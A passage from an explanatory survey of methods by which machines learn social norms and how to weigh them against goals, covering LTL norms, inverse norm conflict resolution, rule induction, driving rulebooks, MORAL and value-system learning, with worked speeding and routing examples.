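- **Until**: "stopped until the light is green" requires the car to stay put up to that moment, and also requires the moment to come.

There is also a "next", for the following step. Combinations can express norms about sequences, such as "always (if a car has just merged ahead, then no yielding until past the merge point)". A program can translate each sentence into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the part of the history that matters to that norm. The planner then works with pairs of world and automaton states. The automaton's state supplies the memory that plain IRL lacked, and the norm's designer doesn't have to think about it separately.

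Sometimes an agent cannot satisfy all its norms at once. Kasenberg and Scheutz then let it ignore a norm on some steps, for a price. The violation cost of a path is the smallest number of steps that one would have to delete so that the rest of the path satisfies the norm. With steps of one minute, the speeding trip in the worked example has a violation cost of 10 for "always (at or below the limit)", because deleting the 10 fast minutes leaves a lawful trip. (The full definition discounts later steps, which keeps the cost of an endless path finite.)

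This measure is crude, because running a red light may take a car only one step and would then count as a tenth as bad as the speeding trip if the two norms had equal weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the violation lasts, and they expect other measures to fit into the same framework.

The total cost of a path is a weighted sum,

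total cost = w₁ × (steps ignored for norm 1) + w₂ × (steps ignored for norm 2) + …

and the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. This framework has no separate reward. The individual goal enters as one more norm, such as "always (at the hospital)", which costs something on every step before arrival. Only the ratios between the weights affect behaviour, so the method makes them add up to 1.

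### Working back from behaviour to weights

Inverse norm conflict resolution solves the inverse of this planner's problem. Given the list of norms and some demonstrations, it searches for the weights under which the best policy comes closest to what the demonstrator did.

The program first estimates the observed policy by treating every action the demonstrator took at least once in a given state as equally good. It then picks a set of weights, computes the expected total cost of each action under them, and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is again the rationality parameter. It adds up the KL divergence between the observed policy and these probabilities at each state along the demonstrator's paths. Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this sum, and repeats. To save time, it calculates that direction without accounting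 for how a change in the weights would also change the planner's later actions.

The first step discards how often a driver makes each choice, which maximum-entropy IRL uses. The program therefore doesn't distinguish a driver who speeds on one ordinary trip in ten from one who speeds on every second trip. In the worked example, this would set w to 0.6, where the two options tie, instead of 0.82.

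Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. Its goals are to spend as much time as possible in the top-left "good" cell and to stay out of the "bad" cell directly between them. Each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions, so even passing near the bad cell risks entering it. The two norms are "always in the good cell", with weight w₁, and "always outside the bad cell", with weight w₂.

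The best behaviour changes abruptly at certain values of the ratio w₂/w₁, which gives four patterns of behaviour. For each pattern, Kasenberg and Scheutz picked one pair of true weights and had their planner produce ten demonstrations of ten steps each. They also gave the learner two distracting norms that required the exact opposite of the real ones.

| Best behaviour | Range of w₂/w₁ | True weights | Recovered weights | Same policy? |
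|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad cell | below about 1.82 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | yes |
| Through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | yes |
| Along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | yes |
| Avoid the bad cell, forget the good one | above 14 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | not everywhere |

In the first three cases, the learner reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, even in cells the demonstrator had never visited, and gave the distracting norms almost no weight. But it did not recover the true weights. In the first case, the demonstrator weighted both norms equally, while the learner gave the norm about the good cell twice the weight of the norm about the bad one. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected this, because any ratio below 1.82 leads to the same path, and they note that more varied demonstrations would narrow the range.

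In the fourth case, the learner gave the good cell no weight and gave a weight of 0.066 to the distracting norm of staying away from it. The resulting policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error, and report that larger values work better but more slowly. The demonstrations may also have contributed, since an agent that has given up on the good cell acts much like one that never wanted to be there.

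The demonstrations came from the researchers' own planner, which makes no mistakes, in a world of nine cells. Scaling up is difficult because the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm has its own automaton, and at each step the planner evaluates every combination of norms it might suspend. Four norms give 16 combinations, and twenty give over a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method impractical for real systems as it stands.

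Basic methods that enforce LTL constraints also handle some ordinary rules badly, namely duties that apply only after another duty has been broken. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a driver who must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front.

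### Learning the rules as well

Inverse norm conflict resolution needs a list of candidate norms. Other methods try to learn the list, but some rule will fit almost any behaviour. Kasenberg and colleagues showed this with simulated agents that followed random rewards and no norms. Their program, which searches for LTL sentences that fit the demonstrations, still found rules. Following these rules often earned nearly as much reward as the agents got. The researchers see this as an advantage of explicit rules, which can predict behaviour that rules did not produce. But it also means that a rule can fit people's behaviour without being a norm they hold.

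A group offers better evidence than one person, because different people pursue different goals but share many norms. If several drivers with different destinations all give up time at the same spot, a rule is a likely explanation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner on this idea. It starts by giving each candidate norm a low probability. For each norm, it then calculates how likely the other agents' observed actions would be if they were pursuing their own interests subject to that norm, and updates the norm's probability by Bayes' rule. An agent that passes up an easy gain raises the probability of any norm that forbids taking it. A single violation lowers a norm's probability but does not rule the norm out, as it would in Scobee and Sastry's method.

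The test used a simulated world where agents gather apples, which grow more slowly as a river gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The newcomer watched for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate norms, accepting a norm once its probability reached 95%.

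By the end, the learner had accepted 83% of the real norms on average. Earlier methods that learn habits from punishment, by contrast, need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the learner accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, that share fell to 6%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan trace the false norms to two main causes. Some norms concerned things that never happened. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer inferred a ban on doing so. Others overlapped with real norms, such as the same duty with a different pollution threshold. The learner updates each norm separately to save computation, so behaviour that one norm already explains still raises its confidence in the overlapping ones. The newcomer also underestimated a real norm.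 Its confidence that farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner averaged only 0.4, because farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed.

The learner infers which norms exist but not how much each one counts, which is the more important gap for a machine that has to make trade-offs. Its reward includes a penalty for each violation, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set that penalty high themselves so that the learner would obey whatever norms it learned.

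Inductive logic programming instead searches for short logical rules that cover a set of examples. From many examples of wrong moves, it might infer that moves that leave the road are wrong. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines it with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The network first learns to reach its goal without any norms. The program then looks for an action that the network rates highest but that no expert ever took, and marks it as suspect. The logic component infers a rule from the suspect actions, the program changes the reward to penalize breaking it, and the network trains again. A person can reject a rule or suggest an example in any round.

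In a traffic simulator, the system learned human-readable rules to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added a pothole that blocked the road and experts who drove around it. If staying on the road had been a hard constraint, the car would have been stuck, but leaving the road only carried a penalty. The system also gives newer rules larger penalties than older ones. The car learned to leave the road briefly, pass the pothole and return.

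In this small case, a machine learns a norm and then an exception to it. The account gives no error rates or comparison with other methods, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does. The new rule took precedence because it was newer, so the exception doesn't reflect how strongly the experts cared about staying on the road.

### Weights or a ranking?

A designer who distrusts learned weights can rank the rules instead, as in the rulebooks mentioned earlier. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's driverless cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. A speed limit rule could measure the time spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If the rules form a single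 ranking, the car compares its options on the top rule and moves to the next only if options tie.

The choice between weights and a ranking can change what a car does. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and has two options. Keeping a safe distance from cyclists ranks above not crossing a solid line. For the weighted sum, the two rules have weights of 10 and 1 per second. All the numbers are invented.

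| Option | Seconds too close to the cyclist | Seconds over the line | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Pull out wide | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The ranking picks the wide pass because it is better on the top rule, regardless of anything else. The weighted sum picks the squeeze. Raising the first weight to 30 would make the two agree here, but they would disagree again if the wide pass took 40 seconds. A weighted sum can match a ranking in every case only if violations have a smallest and a largest possible size. If violations are measured in whole seconds and time over the line never exceeds 60 seconds, any first weight above 60 would work.

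Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use this fact in the method AIhub describes. People rank the norms, and an algorithm calculates how large each penalty must be so that an agent that learns the best behaviour will respect the ranking. In one test, a simulated agent had to stay out of dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. The agent crossed a dangerous area once, when it had no other way to reach the market. Later it went around a second one, although crossing it would have gained the agent more resources.

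That is good behaviour for an agent whose norms should never yield to profit, but no ranking can describe the speeding driver. If the speed limit ranks above saving time, the driver never speeds, and if it ranks below, the driver always does. A finer ranking could put time in an emergency first, then the limit, then time on ordinary trips. It would get the ordinary trip and the open-road emergency right, but on the congested road it would have the driver speed for 10 minutes to save one minute. The estimated weight of 0.82 predicts speeding on only 4% of such trips. A ranking cannot express that a gain is too small to be worth it unless someone adds a threshold by hand.

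In return, a ranking protects against bad data. Censi and colleagues suggest learning lesser quantities, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, from how people drive locally, while keeping the safety rules on top. Then even hostile data could not make the car trade safety away. They also allow a rulebook to leave some pairs of rules unranked, so that a regulator can settle the important priorities and let developers fill in the rest. When two rules share a rank, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) breaks the tie with violation scores, preferring the path whose worst score on those rules is smaller. The size of a violation therefore matters only among rules of equal rank.

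Priorities can also come from data, as Censi and colleagues remark in passing. *ScenicRules* (2026) compares a rulebook with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths and finds that they disagree on about 20% of the pairs. That may be close to the limit for any single standard, since the typical annotator agrees with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time. The best order of priorities depended on the scenario, and rulebooks fitted to each scenario were more accurate than one rulebook for all of them. For example, the default rulebook favours evasive moves, such as changing lanes to leave more room, but in one scenario the order that best matched people's preferences ranked being easy for others to interpret above that extra margin of safety.

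If people weigh amounts, we would expect the order to shift, because the rule that wins would depend on how much is at stake on each side. The order could also shift because people apply different norms in different places. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to keep the scenario fixed and vary only the size of each violation.

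## What if people weigh the same norms differently?

The estimate of 0.82 for the norm weight w was based on the assumption that one driver made every recorded trip. Suppose instead that two people share the car and drive equally often. One is hurried and speeds on 20% of ordinary trips, which corresponds to a w of 0.74. The other is careful, has a w of 2, and almost never speeds on an ordinary trip. Together they speed on 10% of trips, so fitting one reward to the whole record again gives a w of 0.82. The prediction would then be that either driver speeds 98% of the time when late for an interview. That is about right for the hurried driver, who would speed 99% of the time, but the careful driver would speed on about one such trip in 3,000.

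The fitted weight of 0.82 matches neither person's weight and is below their average of 1.37. If the careful driver's w were 20 instead of 2, the estimate would still be 0.82, because that driver already never speeds on ordinary trips and a higher weight would not change their behavior. People who care intensely about a norm therefore have no more influence on the estimate than people who care just enough to follow it.

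A learner can also adopt one side of a disagreement instead of a compromise. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) had copies of the language model GPT-4 play a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An assistant, also built on GPT-4, wrote itself a policy to match the players' behaviour. When 80% of the norms in the group were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the runs produced a selfish assistant and the rest an altruistic one, so the runs together reflected the group's mix of norms, but each assistant followed only one.

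### Keeping the rewards apart

Alternatively, a multi-objective MDP keeps a separate reward for each thing that people might weigh differently. It is an ordinary MDP except that each step earns a list of numbers instead of one. For the two drivers, the list could have one number for minutes on the road and one for minutes above the limit, both negative. To compare options, an agent multiplies each reward by a scalarization weight (v and w in the speeding example) and adds the results. The two drivers have the same rewards and differ only in their weights.

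Some options are bad choices whatever the weights. Here are four ways to make the ordinary trip, two of them new:

| Trip | Minutes on the road | Minutes above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 20 | 0 |
| Speed on some stretches | 17 | 6 |
| Speed as before | 14 | 10 |
| Speed and take a wrong turn | 18 | 10 |

The trip with the wrong turn takes longer than speeding as before and breaks the norm just as much. The other three trips are Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving on one objective requires losing on another. Everyone who wants to save time and respect the limit can agree to discard the wrong turn. Choosing among the remaining trips requires weighting these objectives, and people disagree about the weights.

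### Learning the norms first and the weights later

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) separates these two tasks. It learns one reward from each group of demonstrators, then asks a person questions to find out how to weigh the rewards. The thesis behind the method, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), gives a reason for this order. People may be unable to write down a norm as a reward, or to demonstrate some of their values on request, but they generally follow norms in daily life. Their ordinary behaviour can therefore show what the norms are, even if it doesn't show how to balance them.

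For the first task, MORAL uses adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is an agent that tries to imitate the demonstrators. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the demonstrators' actions from the agent's. It estimates the probability that an action a in state s came from a demonstrator as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes that action, and f is a score that the discriminator learns. If demonstrators take an action more often than the agent does, training pushes f up. The agent, in turn, earns log D − log(1 − D) for each action, which simplifies to f − log π. It therefore does best by taking actions with a high f without always taking the same one. At the end of training, f serves as the demonstrators' reward.

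This procedure approximates maximum-entropy IRL without requiring anyone to specify the features or calculate the probability of every route. Peschl and colleagues then divide each group's reward by the total that the agent imitating that group earns, so that no group's reward dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

The second task begins with a probability distribution over the scalarization weights, with all allowed values equally likely. The program trains an agent on the average weights for a while, shows a person two paths that the agent has taken, and asks which is better. It assumes that the person answers according to

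P(path 1 preferred) = exp(total₁) / (exp(total₁) + exp(total₂))

This is the formula that gave the probability of speeding earlier, applied to answers instead of actions. The program updates the distribution using Bayes' rule and repeats the cycle.

Suppose that w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and the program asks about speeding on the ordinary trip. A person with a w of 0.5 would have a 27% chance of preferring the lawful trip, compared with 98% for a person with a w of 1. The probability that w is 1 therefore rises from 50% to 78% if the person chooses the lawful trip, and falls to 2% if they choose speeding. Asking about the emergency on an open road would reveal almost nothing about w, since people with either weight would speed. MORAL therefore looks for pairs of paths where either answer would be informative. It can only choose from paths that the agent currently takes, so it may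 never ask about better behavior that the agent hasn't discovered.

Peschl and colleagues prove that when all the rewards come from demonstrations and the weights add up to 1, the best policy minimizes a weighted average of its KL divergences from the groups' behaviour. Minimizing this average means multiplying the groups' probabilities for each path, each raised to the power of its group's weight, and then rescaling. If one group takes a path half the time and another takes it once in 10,000 times, equal weights give the path a probability of about 0.7% before rescaling, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give about 25%. A path is therefore unlikely under the combined policy if any group with a substantial weight strongly avoids it.

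### The emergency and the deliveries

MORAL's first test, called Emergency, uses a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The agent has 75 steps to escort people out or fight the fire. A hand-written reward gives it 0.1 points for each step at the extinguisher but nothing for helping people, so the program learned that norm from 50 demonstrations by a simulated agent that tried to save as many people as possible. A simulated person then answered 25 questions, always preferring the path that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties.

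The agent trained with MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.08 steps fighting the fire. Peschl and colleagues compared it with a well-known method that learns a single reward from answers alone. After 1,000 questions, that method's agent saved 5.62 people but fought the fire for only 12.32 steps. MORAL's agent consistently saved everyone after 10 questions, and the other 15 helped it spend more time fighting the fire.

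MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it had the demonstrations and the hand-written fire reward as well as the answers. The other method had to learn about both objectives from the answers alone, and Peschl and colleagues suspect that it lost what it had learned about the fire while learning to save more people. The result is therefore better evidence of the value of extra information than of how to handle disagreement. The demonstrations came from only one source, and the answers followed a strict priority order. A weighted sum can imitate that order here because firefighting can earn at most 7.5 points.

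The Delivery test includes a real conflict. The agent has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, with 12 opportunities for each. The grid also contains eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. One simulated demonstrator helps people and the other cleans, but both try to avoid the vases. Deliveries earn a hand-written reward that doesn't account for vases. The simulated person who answers the questions wants a particular mix of the three activities, such as three deliveries for each person helped and each tile cleaned. Peschl and colleagues tried every ratio made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

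With 25 questions per run, most of the trained agents came very close to the requested mix, and few were clearly worse than another agent on every activity. The program could therefore learn the norms from one set of demonstrations and reuse them for many trade-offs. But when Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agents' behaviour moved sharply away from the requested mix. Real people would probably be at least that inconsistent.

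### Could hostile answers undo a norm?

Peschl and colleagues also simulated someone who always preferred the path with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. The simulated person's answers could only shift weight between the helper's reward and the cleaner's. Both demonstrators avoided vases, so no combination of the two rewards made breaking them attractive.

This protection is useful. If every group of drivers slows down near schools, for example, one person who answers the questions maliciously shouldn't be able to teach the car to speed past them. But as Peschl and colleagues point out, the protection depends on every reward in the sum being safe on its own. Their vase test left out the reward for deliveries. In the main Delivery test, which included it, agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases. A hostile person could have exploited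 this by always preferring more deliveries.

The exception matters because norms conflict with individual goals, and a goal's reward usually doesn't include the norm. A reward for arriving quickly doesn't account for pedestrians, so as its weight grows, it can outweigh a norm that every demonstrator followed. To keep the protection in a task like this, a designer needs to include the shared norms in the goal's reward or limit the goal's weight.

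Peschl and colleagues also found that agents trained from scratch on a learned reward did worse than the agents trained while that reward was being learned. The rewards had apparently become tied to the situations that came up during training, so a machine that relies on them in new situations would need better ones.

### One person settles the weights

MORAL can learn from demonstrators who disagree, but one person's answers decide which compromise the agent adopts. If several people took turns answering, the program would treat them as one inconsistent person, and the two drivers' original problem would return at this stage. Someone also has to sort the demonstrations into groups beforehand, which Peschl and colleagues expect to be impractical with large amounts of real data. They suggest a program could look for different patterns of behaviour instead.

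Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's weights separately in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study values instead of norms. A value here is an abstract concept that guides behaviour, such as efficiency or fairness, and a person's value system is how that person ranks options in light of several values. The model of the environment includes norms only through their effects, such as the chance that a speeding driver is caught and fined.

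The program first learns what each value means in a particular domain, expressed as a score for how well an option serves that value. Then it estimates how much weight each agent gives to each score.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the idea with two routes. One goes through the city centre and is slightly faster, but the car burns more fuel in the congestion. The other uses the highway. The scores are negative because they measure costs:

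| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This traveller gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, yet prefers the highway, which is worse on efficiency. The highway's advantage in fuel (0.8) outweighs its disadvantage in time (0.3), even when the latter is counted twice. A traveller who put efficiency strictly first would have chosen the city centre. An observer who sees only the choice can infer that this traveller's weight on efficiency is less than about 2.7 times the weight on sustainability.

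"Twice the weight" also means nothing without units. If the same times were recorded in units half as large, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals would then be −9.2 and −9.6, and the city centre would have the higher total. Two people's weights can therefore be compared only if they apply to the same scores.

### From meanings to weights

This is why the first step has to measure the size of differences as well as their direction. Behaviour alone is a poor guide because if a person always chooses option a over b and c, an observer cannot tell which of b and c is worse. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead use experts who compare pairs of paths on one value at a time and rate how much better one path is with a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two are equal. Compared with the highway, the city-centre route would get about 0.57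 on efficiency, a slight advantage, and 0.31 on sustainability. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these numbers.

If the network fits the numbers perfectly and a chain of comparisons links all the paths, the learned scores of those paths differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. But few people can give exact comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating them with ratings on a scale, and they list the amount of expert input needed as a drawback.

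For the second step, they use a form of maximum-entropy IRL, with the learned scores in place of features.

They tested both steps in two simulated settings. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building, with two values to guide it. Professionalism means following good practice, such as having the right equipment before trying to contain the fire. Proximity means saving lives no matter what. With scores learned from 10,000 comparisons, the program ranked random pairs of paths correctly about 99% of the time. It then recovered the weights of six different agents almost exactly. For an agent with true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601.

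Roadworld uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and values of sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned the scores almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons, and for all ten agents it found weights that reproduced their routes exactly, apart from ties. But the weights themselves were sometimes wrong. These are five of the ten agents:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
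|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The second agent in the table does not care about sustainability, but the program gave sustainability a weight of almost 0.15. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on this network, so different weights can lead to the same routes.

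More trips of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the program worked from the simulated agents' actual policies rather than a sample of their trips, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. Roadworld's agents also always took the best route, which probably contributed to the problem. The firefighters sometimes took a worse action, and occasional lapses make a weight easier to estimate, as they did for the speeding driver.

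The error would show on a road that saved time but used more fuel. Suppose a new road scores 0.2 better on efficiency and 0.7 worse on sustainability, with equal comfort. The agent that ignores sustainability would take it. With the recovered weights, however, the gain is 0.09 and the loss is 0.10, so a machine acting for that agent would avoid the road. Two norms can be confused in the same way. If speeding endangers pedestrians on every road in the data, we can't tell whether a driver who obeys the limit cares about the limit or the pedestrians.

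In both settings, the simulated agents choose actions according to their values, and their individual goals can only break ties. To describe the driver who speeds to an interview, a designer would have to count saving time as one of the values. Roadworld does something similar with efficiency, but then the weights no longer separate what the driver wants personally from what the driver thinks is right.

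### Groups with similar weights

Estimating weights for every individual requires data on each one. A companion paper by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, groups people with similar weights and learns one policy for each group. It uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. For each pair of paths, an agent states which one serves each value better and which one it prefers overall.

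The program learns one set of scores for the whole society and several sets of weights, one for each group of agents. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best reproduce the agent's answers, adjusts the scores and weights to fit these assignments better, and repeats both steps. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so one neural network can act for any group. The agents also answer new questions about paths that this policy produces. The aim is to reproduce as many of the agents' preferences as possible without creating groups that hardly differ.

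One test used a smaller version of Firefighters with 15 simulated agents, three for each of five sets of weights. On pairs of paths that the program had not trained on, the groups' weights reproduced 96.8% of the agents' preferences. An existing method that doesn't group agents reached 92.2% when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues grouped them by its results. An earlier version of their program, which collects no new preferences during training, reached 91.5%. The new program found four groups in eight of ten runs and five groups in the other two.

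A second test involved a car with values of achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The 28 agents had 14 different sets of weights. The program sorted them into four to six groups and reproduced 90.8% of their preferences, compared with 89.0% and 77.1% for the other two methods. It was less successful at learning what the values meant, as its scores matched the agents' judgments in 88% of comparisons about safety but only 75% of those about comfort.

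The groups' policies were good but often not the best available. In Firefighters, only 47.1% achieved results exactly on the true Pareto front, where no objective can be improved without worsening another, though most came close. Two groups with different weights sometimes received policies that behaved identically. Results also varied between runs, and all the agents were simulated.

Such a scheme can easily miss a small group, because the main measure of success is an average over all agents. If a program misjudges 40% of one person's preferences in a society of 100 and is right about everyone else's, it still scores 99.6%. The careful driver could be that person, and assigning them to a group of hurried drivers would barely lower the score.

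### Whose weights should a shared machine use?

Separate policies work well when the person who sets the weights also bears the consequences. If one traveller prefers comfort and another prefers to save fuel, a navigation program can send them along different routes. A speed limit is harder to handle this way because the car can drive at only one speed, which also affects people outside it. The passenger may belong to a group that weighs the limit lightly, while people crossing the road belong to a group that weighs it heavily. Splitting people into groups describes this disagreement accurately but does not resolve it.

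One could combine the weights into a single set, as several earlier methods do. That requires a common scale for different people's weights, which choices alone do not provide. If both drivers always take the better option, their behaviour depends only on the ratio of v to w, so there is no natural way to say how strongly one cares compared with the other. Here are three ways to average the hurried driver, whose w is 0.74, and the careful driver, whose w is 2:

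| What the average holds equal | Combined w |
|---|---|
| The value of an ordinary minute | 1.37 |
| The sum of each driver's two weights | 1.20 |
| The cost of a minute above the limit | 1.08 |

The person who is late for an interview should speed only if w is below 1.2. The first average makes the car keep to the limit, the last makes it speed, and the middle one makes the two options almost exactly equal. All three averages use the same information about the same two people. Making each person's weights add up to 1, as the work on societies does, would determine how much each person's view counts in an average.

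Whether everyone's weights deserve to count at all is a separate question of justification, which, as Peschl notes, a technical method does not settle.

### Do people mean the same thing by a value?

Both 2026 papers assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This assumption makes the weights comparable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think it reasonable in fields such as medicine, where professionals share an understanding of values like autonomy, but they recognize that it can fail. Fairness, for instance, can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. In their simulations, all the agents shared one true meaning for each value, so the results don't show how the methods would perform if agents disagreed about what a value means.

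If people do mean different things by the same norm, a program can wrongly infer that they weigh it differently. Suppose one driver takes safety to mean staying below the limit, and another takes it to mean matching the speed of the surrounding traffic. On a motorway where everyone else drives 10 km/h over the limit, the second driver does too. A program that scores safety by minutes above the limit would assign this driver a low weight on safety. It would then predict speeding on a street where other cars keep to the limit, although the driver would match them there too.

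MORAL doesn't need a shared definition of safety, because it learns a complete reward from each group. But its rewards are opaque neural networks, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attach their weights to named values.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

All of these methods add up the separate rewards, which rules out some preferences that people could reasonably have, such as a taste for moderation. In the earlier table of trips, speeding on some stretches takes 17 minutes, 6 of them above the limit. With v at 1, this trip beats the lawful one only if w is below 0.5 and beats speeding as before only if w is above 0.75, so no w makes it the best choice. It therefore falls outside what Peschl and colleagues call the "convex coverage set", the set of Pareto-optimal policies that are best under some choice of weights. Under any method that assumes a weighted sum, a driver who consistently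 takes this trip would appear irrational.

A coin toss between the lawful trip and speeding as before would average 17 minutes on the road, with only 5 minutes above the limit. These averages are better than the moderate trip's. But a driver who wants to avoid both long delays and long stretches of speeding would reject the coin toss, because every trip would involve one or the other.

A weighted sum also cannot represent a driver who tolerates a few minutes above the limit but refuses any more. Its weights stay the same everywhere, as in the worked example. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a traveller who generally prefers efficiency but puts sustainability first in densely populated areas. They propose using different weights in different contexts, under conditions that a person can read, rather than replacing the sum with a more flexible but opaque neural network.

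Some of these preferences fit into a weighted sum if the designer defines the rewards more finely. For example, minutes above the limit near a school can have their own reward, and the sixth minute of speeding can carry a larger penalty than the fifth if the state records how many minutes of speeding have already occurred.

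## How does an agent act once it has learned both the goal and the norm?

To drive a car, an agent that has learned what a minute is worth and how much a norm weighs still needs a procedure that turns the two into an action at every step. Researchers have built two kinds. The first merges the goal and the norm into a single reward before planning, as in the worked example's comparison of 6v with 10w. MORAL does this with several learned rewards. The second trains one policy for the goal and another for the norm, then adds an orchestrator, a component that determines at each step how far to follow each policy.

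Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, keep two policies mainly so that an observer can see which one is in control at each moment. They add that people may be good at demonstrating what not to do without being good at the task, so a policy that learned the task separately can fill the gap. The agent may also find combinations that no demonstrator thought of.

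### Two good policies can make a bad trip

Switching between policies has a drawback, as an invented example shows. A car has to reach a hospital. The eastern road takes 10 minutes, but after 8 minutes it reaches a buses-only bridge. The western road takes 20 minutes and is legal for the car throughout. Wherever the car is, the goal-seeking policy sends it along the fastest route to the hospital, and the norm-following policy sends it along the fastest legal route.

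| Policy in control | Minutes | Uses the bus bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking throughout | 10 | yes |
| Norm-following throughout | 20 | no |
| Goal-seeking for 6 minutes, then norm-following | 32 | no |
| Goal-seeking for 6 minutes, norm-following for 10, then goal-seeking | 30 | yes |

On the last trip, the car drives 6 minutes east, turns back, drives 4 minutes along the western road, then turns round again and crosses the bridge. The trip takes three times as long as the fastest one and still breaks the rule. Each turn was sensible under the policy that selected it, but each policy selected turns as if it would control the car for the rest of the trip.

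A tidier switching rule can do even worse. Suppose the norm-following policy takes over only when the car is within 3 minutes of the bridge. The car drives east for 5 minutes, comes within that range, and the norm-following policy turns it back. As soon as the car is out of range, the goal-seeking policy turns it around again. The cycle repeats, so the car never reaches its destination.

A planner with a merged reward avoids this problem because it compares the 10 extra minutes with the penalty for using the bridge before setting off, then stays on the road it chose unless something changes. If a minute is worth 5, as in the emergency, it uses the bridge whenever the penalty is below 50.

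### Rewarding what people usually do

An early version of the merged design is ethics shaping, which Wu and Lin (2017) proposed in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted the designer of a shopping robot to concentrate on shopping, without foreseeing every situation that calls for good conduct, such as a lost child or a wet floor. IRL could learn good conduct from shoppers, but records of people pursuing the robot's exact goal are expensive to collect. Wu and Lin therefore use records of people doing any activity, on the assumption that most people behave ethically most of the time.

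From these records, the program estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state. During training, it compares this estimate with the agent's own policy and adjusts the reward in two cases:

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the action earns a penalty.
- If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to take it, the action earns a bonus.

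The size of the adjustment is a constant times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the human policy in that state, so it shrinks as the two policies become more alike.

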